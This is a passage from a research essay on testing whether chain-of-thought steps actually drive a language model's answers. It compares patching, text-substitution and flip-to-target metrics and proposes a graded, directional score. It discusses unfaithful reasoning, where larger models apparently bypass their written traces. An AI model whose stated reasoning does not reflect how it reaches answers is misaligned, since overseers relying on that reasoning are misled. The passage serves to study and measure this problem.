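The patch may instead be an incomplete substitution. At each layer, later words can draw on that layer's version of the earlier text. Patching layer 8 leaves the original name, Wug, in the layers below, where the model may still use it as a backup. The method also cuts off part of a name when the two names differ in length. Of the roughly 197 patches that failed at layer 8, 111 succeeded as text edits. The text edits also exceeded the supposed ceiling of 83%, which suggests that the ceiling limits patching, not how much the steps can influence the answer.

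Patching could still show where in the network the step has its effect, which text editing can't. In Qwen3-4B the effect disappeared by layer 20 of 36, so the model had presumably read the step before then.

### The case against measuring degradation

Earlier studies of this kind patched the internal values at reasoning steps and measured how much the model's performance fell. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane object that a drop in performance shows that the reasoning tokens matter, but not that the model used their content to reach its answer. Overwriting part of a network may disrupt it enough to lower performance even if the answer doesn't depend on that content.

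The same objection applies to measuring the drop in the original answer's probability after an edit. If changing 42 to 43 in a step lowers the probability of 42 by thirty points, those points may have moved to 43 or spread over a hundred other numbers. Only a shift to 43 shows that the model carried the edited number through to its answer.

The objection is a good one against scores that ignore which answer the model shifts toward, but graded scores can include that direction. A flip test has the same fault if it accepts any new answer. Researchers can measure how much probability moves to the predicted answer, which gives a score that is both graded and directional.

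Flip-to-target is at the other extreme, because it gives a step credit only if the predicted answer becomes the most likely one. Suppose three steps each add 6 to the logit of 42, and "other" has a logit of 2. A researcher changes one step to 43. The logit of 42 falls to 12 and the logit of 43 rises to 6, so 43 has a probability of only 0.0025. The step fails the test although it contributed as much as each of the others. With two capped steps, 42 and 43 tie, so whether the step passes depends on how the researcher breaks ties.

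### When the question still supplies the old value

The lookup problems contain little redundancy of this kind. Each name appears in one step, the next step depends on it, and the model rewrites all the later steps. The main redundancy is the original fact in the prompt, where Dax's teacher is still Wug.

The results don't show exactly how often the model returned to that fact. At most 19% of the patches led to some other wrong answer, so between 4% and 23% left the original answer in place at layer 8. Some of these steps may have been unused, but others may have been used and then outweighed by the prompt.

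In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) show how much such a backup can matter. They changed numbers in an early GPT-4 version's reasoning on four sets of arithmetic word problems, deleted the text that followed, and let the model continue. The table shows how often it still reached the original, correct answer.

| What the researchers changed | Original answer, range over four sets |
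|---|---|
| A number that also appeared earlier, in the question or the reasoning | 95–99% |
| The first appearance of a calculated result | 74–79% |
| The first two appearances of a calculated result | 26–54% |

In the first case the model could copy the old number from the page, and in the second it had to recalculate the number. Flip-to-target would therefore classify almost every copied number as not load-bearing. But in 58–73% of cases with copied numbers, GPT-4 pointed out the error, redid the calculation or restated the correct number, which suggests it had often read the changed step.

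Removing the old result can't explain the further fall in the last row, because that result was already missing in the second case. The second copy of the wrong number probably made the model more likely to use it. Joint substitutions can therefore reveal influence that a single substitution misses, partly because they add support for the new value.

Somov and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B gave the answer implied by an altered checklist 83% of the time when grading chemistry answers, where the grade is the number of items marked true. With altered program traces, it gave the implied answer only 17% of the time. The program and its input were still in the prompt, so a capable model could run the program again and ignore the trace. Among the Qwen models, the rate for program traces fell from 35% for the 8-billion-parameter model to 17% for the largest.

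The researchers then had models pass the trace to a tool that calculated the answer from it, and most of the failures disappeared. They take this to confirm that the larger Qwen models had been bypassing the trace. But the tool removes both the shortcut through the program and any difficulty in calculating from the trace, so we can't tell from the improvement alone which one caused the failures. The fall in performance among larger models is better evidence of a bypass, since larger models should be better at the calculation.

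Even this bypass shows only that the program overrode the trace when the two disagreed. In the unaltered runs, Qwen3-235B's answer matched its trace 74% of the time, and the model may have taken many of those answers from the trace.

### Small models trained on known rules

With a large model, researchers have to guess which routes to the answer it has learned. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small transformers on chains with exactly two routes. For example:

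$$2\times 9-19\;\rightarrow\;18-19\;\rightarrow\;96$$

The first part is the question, the second is the written step, and the third is the answer. The arithmetic wraps around at 97, so 18 − 19 gives 96 instead of −1. A model can calculate the answer from the written step or do both operations at once from the question.

Let *q* be the question and *s* the step. Wang and colleagues define two extreme kinds of model by what they answer for every possible pair of *q* and *s*, including pairs that disagree:

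- Stepwise reasoning always gives the answer implied by *s*, whatever *q* is.
- Skip-step reasoning always gives the answer implied by *q*, whatever *s* is.

If the researchers change 18 − 19 to 30 − 19 and leave the question unchanged, a stepwise model answers 11 and a skip-step model answers 96.

They also controlled how reliable each route was during training. With probability ε₁ they replaced one of the two multiplied numbers in the question with a random one, and with probability ε₂ they replaced the product in the step. The final answer stayed correct for the original question. If ε₁ is 0.01 and ε₂ is 0.1, the question leads to the right answer about 99% of the time and the step about 90%.

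Without noise, both routes always give the right answer, so training doesn't directly reward the model for preferring one. The models still learned to follow the step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards simple rules, since getting the answer from the step takes one operation, while getting it from the question takes two. Models trained on longer questions, which made the direct route harder, kept following the step at higher levels of noise.

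When the steps were unreliable enough, the models switched to answering from the question. With ε₁ at 0.01 and ε₂ at 0.1, a model first followed the step, with an accuracy of about 90%, then entered a mixed mode as training continued, and finally answered from the question, with an accuracy of about 99%. With both noise levels at 0.1, the model was still in the mixed mode when training ended. With ε₁ at 0.1 and ε₂ at 0.01, it kept following the step.

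In the mixed mode, the model answers confidently if the question and the step agree, and spreads its probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers if they disagree. If a researcher substitutes a random number in the step, the top answer will almost always change, so the step would count as a cause under a flip test. But the predicted answer will get a probability of only about 1%, so the step would not count as a cause under flip-to-target.

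Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane are right that the changed answer doesn't show the model calculating from the step. But the step still mattered, because the model answered confidently only when the step agreed with the question. Flip-to-target doesn't detect this kind of influence, where a step confirms an answer without supplying it.

### What a conflict shows about agreement

When the question and the step agree, stepwise and skip-step reasoning predict the same answer. The test can distinguish them only when the question and the step disagree, so it shows which kind of reasoning the answer follows in a conflict. It doesn't directly show which kind produced the answer when both lead to it.

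As with two written steps, a model might use both the question and the step when they agree, but follow the step when they disagree. Such a model would still meet the definition of perfect stepwise reasoning, and no further substitution would distinguish it from a model that uses only the step.

Testing a model when the question and a written step conflict can still provide evidence about how it answers when they agree. The strength of that evidence depends on how the model was trained. A model trained on chains without noise has seen no such conflicts in training and so has had no chance to learn a special rule for them. Its response to one probably reflects how it normally reaches an answer. A model trained on noisy chains has seen many conflicts and may have learned a special rule for them, which would make its response weaker evidence.

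A graded score strengthens the evidence in the noise-free case. Wang and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities before and after a random change to the step, and the average was 24.7. If the model was almost certain before the change, and the measure uses natural logarithms, the original answer typically kept a probability of about *e*⁻²⁴·⁷, or 2 in 100 billion. It would probably have kept more if the question itself had strongly supported that answer. The flip rate was 100%, but it doesn't show how much probability the original answer kept.

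The researchers also examined the internal values of a model trained on noisy chains. These values began to differ sharply between consistent and inconsistent chains as the model entered the mixed mode, and the difference shrank when it switched to relying on the question. This suggests that the network compared the two routes for a time and then largely stopped. A more direct test would use only consistent chains and disable each route inside the network, first separately and then together.

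For large language models, it is harder to infer what happens when the written value agrees with the model's own computation from what happens when the two conflict. These models have seen a lot of text in which people correct mistakes, so they have probably learned how to handle a wrong number. It is also unclear how often they correct themselves silently in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) searched unedited reasoning for errors that a model had corrected without saying so, and found none except where the model had probably seen the problem in training. Silent corrections after an inserted error may therefore reflect the experiment more than how the model usually reasons.

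### A score that is graded and directional

A score that combines the two approaches would measure how much probability each substitution moves to the answer it predicts. Let *v*₀ be the original value in a step, let *v*₁ to *v*ₙ be the substitutes, and let *a*ᵢ be the answer that follows from *v*ᵢ. The average movement is

$$T=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[P(a_i\mid v_i)-P(a_i\mid v_0)\big]$$

The subtraction removes the probability that the predicted answer already had. *T* is close to 1 if the answer always follows the step and 0 if the substitutions never make the predicted answers more likely. *T* measures only the link that the reasoning implies, whereas mutual information detects any regular link between the step and the answer.

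The score is most useful alongside the probability that remains on the old answer. Here is what one substitution would do in four cases:

| Case | Predicted answer | Old answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise model | about 1 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Skip-step model | about 0 | about 1 | about 0 |
| Mixed mode, 97 possible answers | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Chairs, both steps used with a cap | 0.4955 | 0.4955 | 0.009 |

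The old answer's probability would drop sharply in both the first and third cases, although the step's content influenced the answer only in the first. The skip-step model and the mixed model would both fail the flip-to-target test, although the mixed model used the step.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) uses a related measure. It runs a model on two versions of a prompt, copies some internal values from the first run into the second, and measures how far the second run's probabilities move towards the first's. Copying the values at selected tokens, including line breaks and punctuation, moved the probabilities about 2.3 to 8.1 times as far as copying the same number at random. The target is a whole set of probabilities from another run, whereas *T* uses an answer that someone can work out from the step.

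A directional score also saturates, but at the bottom of the scale instead of the top. When one of three supporting steps changes to 43, the probability of 43 rises by only 0.0025, but its log-odds rise by 12. Half of that rise comes from the support that 42 lost, which would help any other number just as much. A researcher can isolate the other half by comparing 43 with a number unrelated to the problem, such as 57. If both start with a logit of 0, the lead of 43 over 57 grows from 0 to 6, which is exactly what the changed step contributes. The lead also grows to 6 with two capped steps.

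The predicted answer should preferably differ from the number written in the step. If a researcher writes 43 and the predicted answer is also 43, the model may become more likely to say 43 just because the number appears in the text. If the question instead asks for the total cost of the chairs at 5 dollars each, writing 43 chairs should produce an answer of 215, which the model can't get by copying.

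The choice of substitutes also matters, as it did for Lewis. Yee and colleagues compared changing a number in the reasoning by 1 with changing it by 101. GPT-4 returned to the correct answer in 73–79% of cases after the small change and 94–100% after the large one, and Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 also recovered more often from large errors. Averaging over both sizes would mix a test of whether the model uses the number with a test of whether it detects an absurd one. Plotting the shift in probability against the size of the change would separate these tests.

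Researchers could also substitute the same new number in two redundant steps. In the chairs example, changing the results of both the multiplication and the addition to 43 avoids a contradiction between them, and the probability of 43 rises to at least 0.98 under the additive, capped and overriding rules. This would show that the number in the two steps influences the answer, but not how much each step contributes. The question would still imply 42, so a model that checks its steps against the question could reject both.
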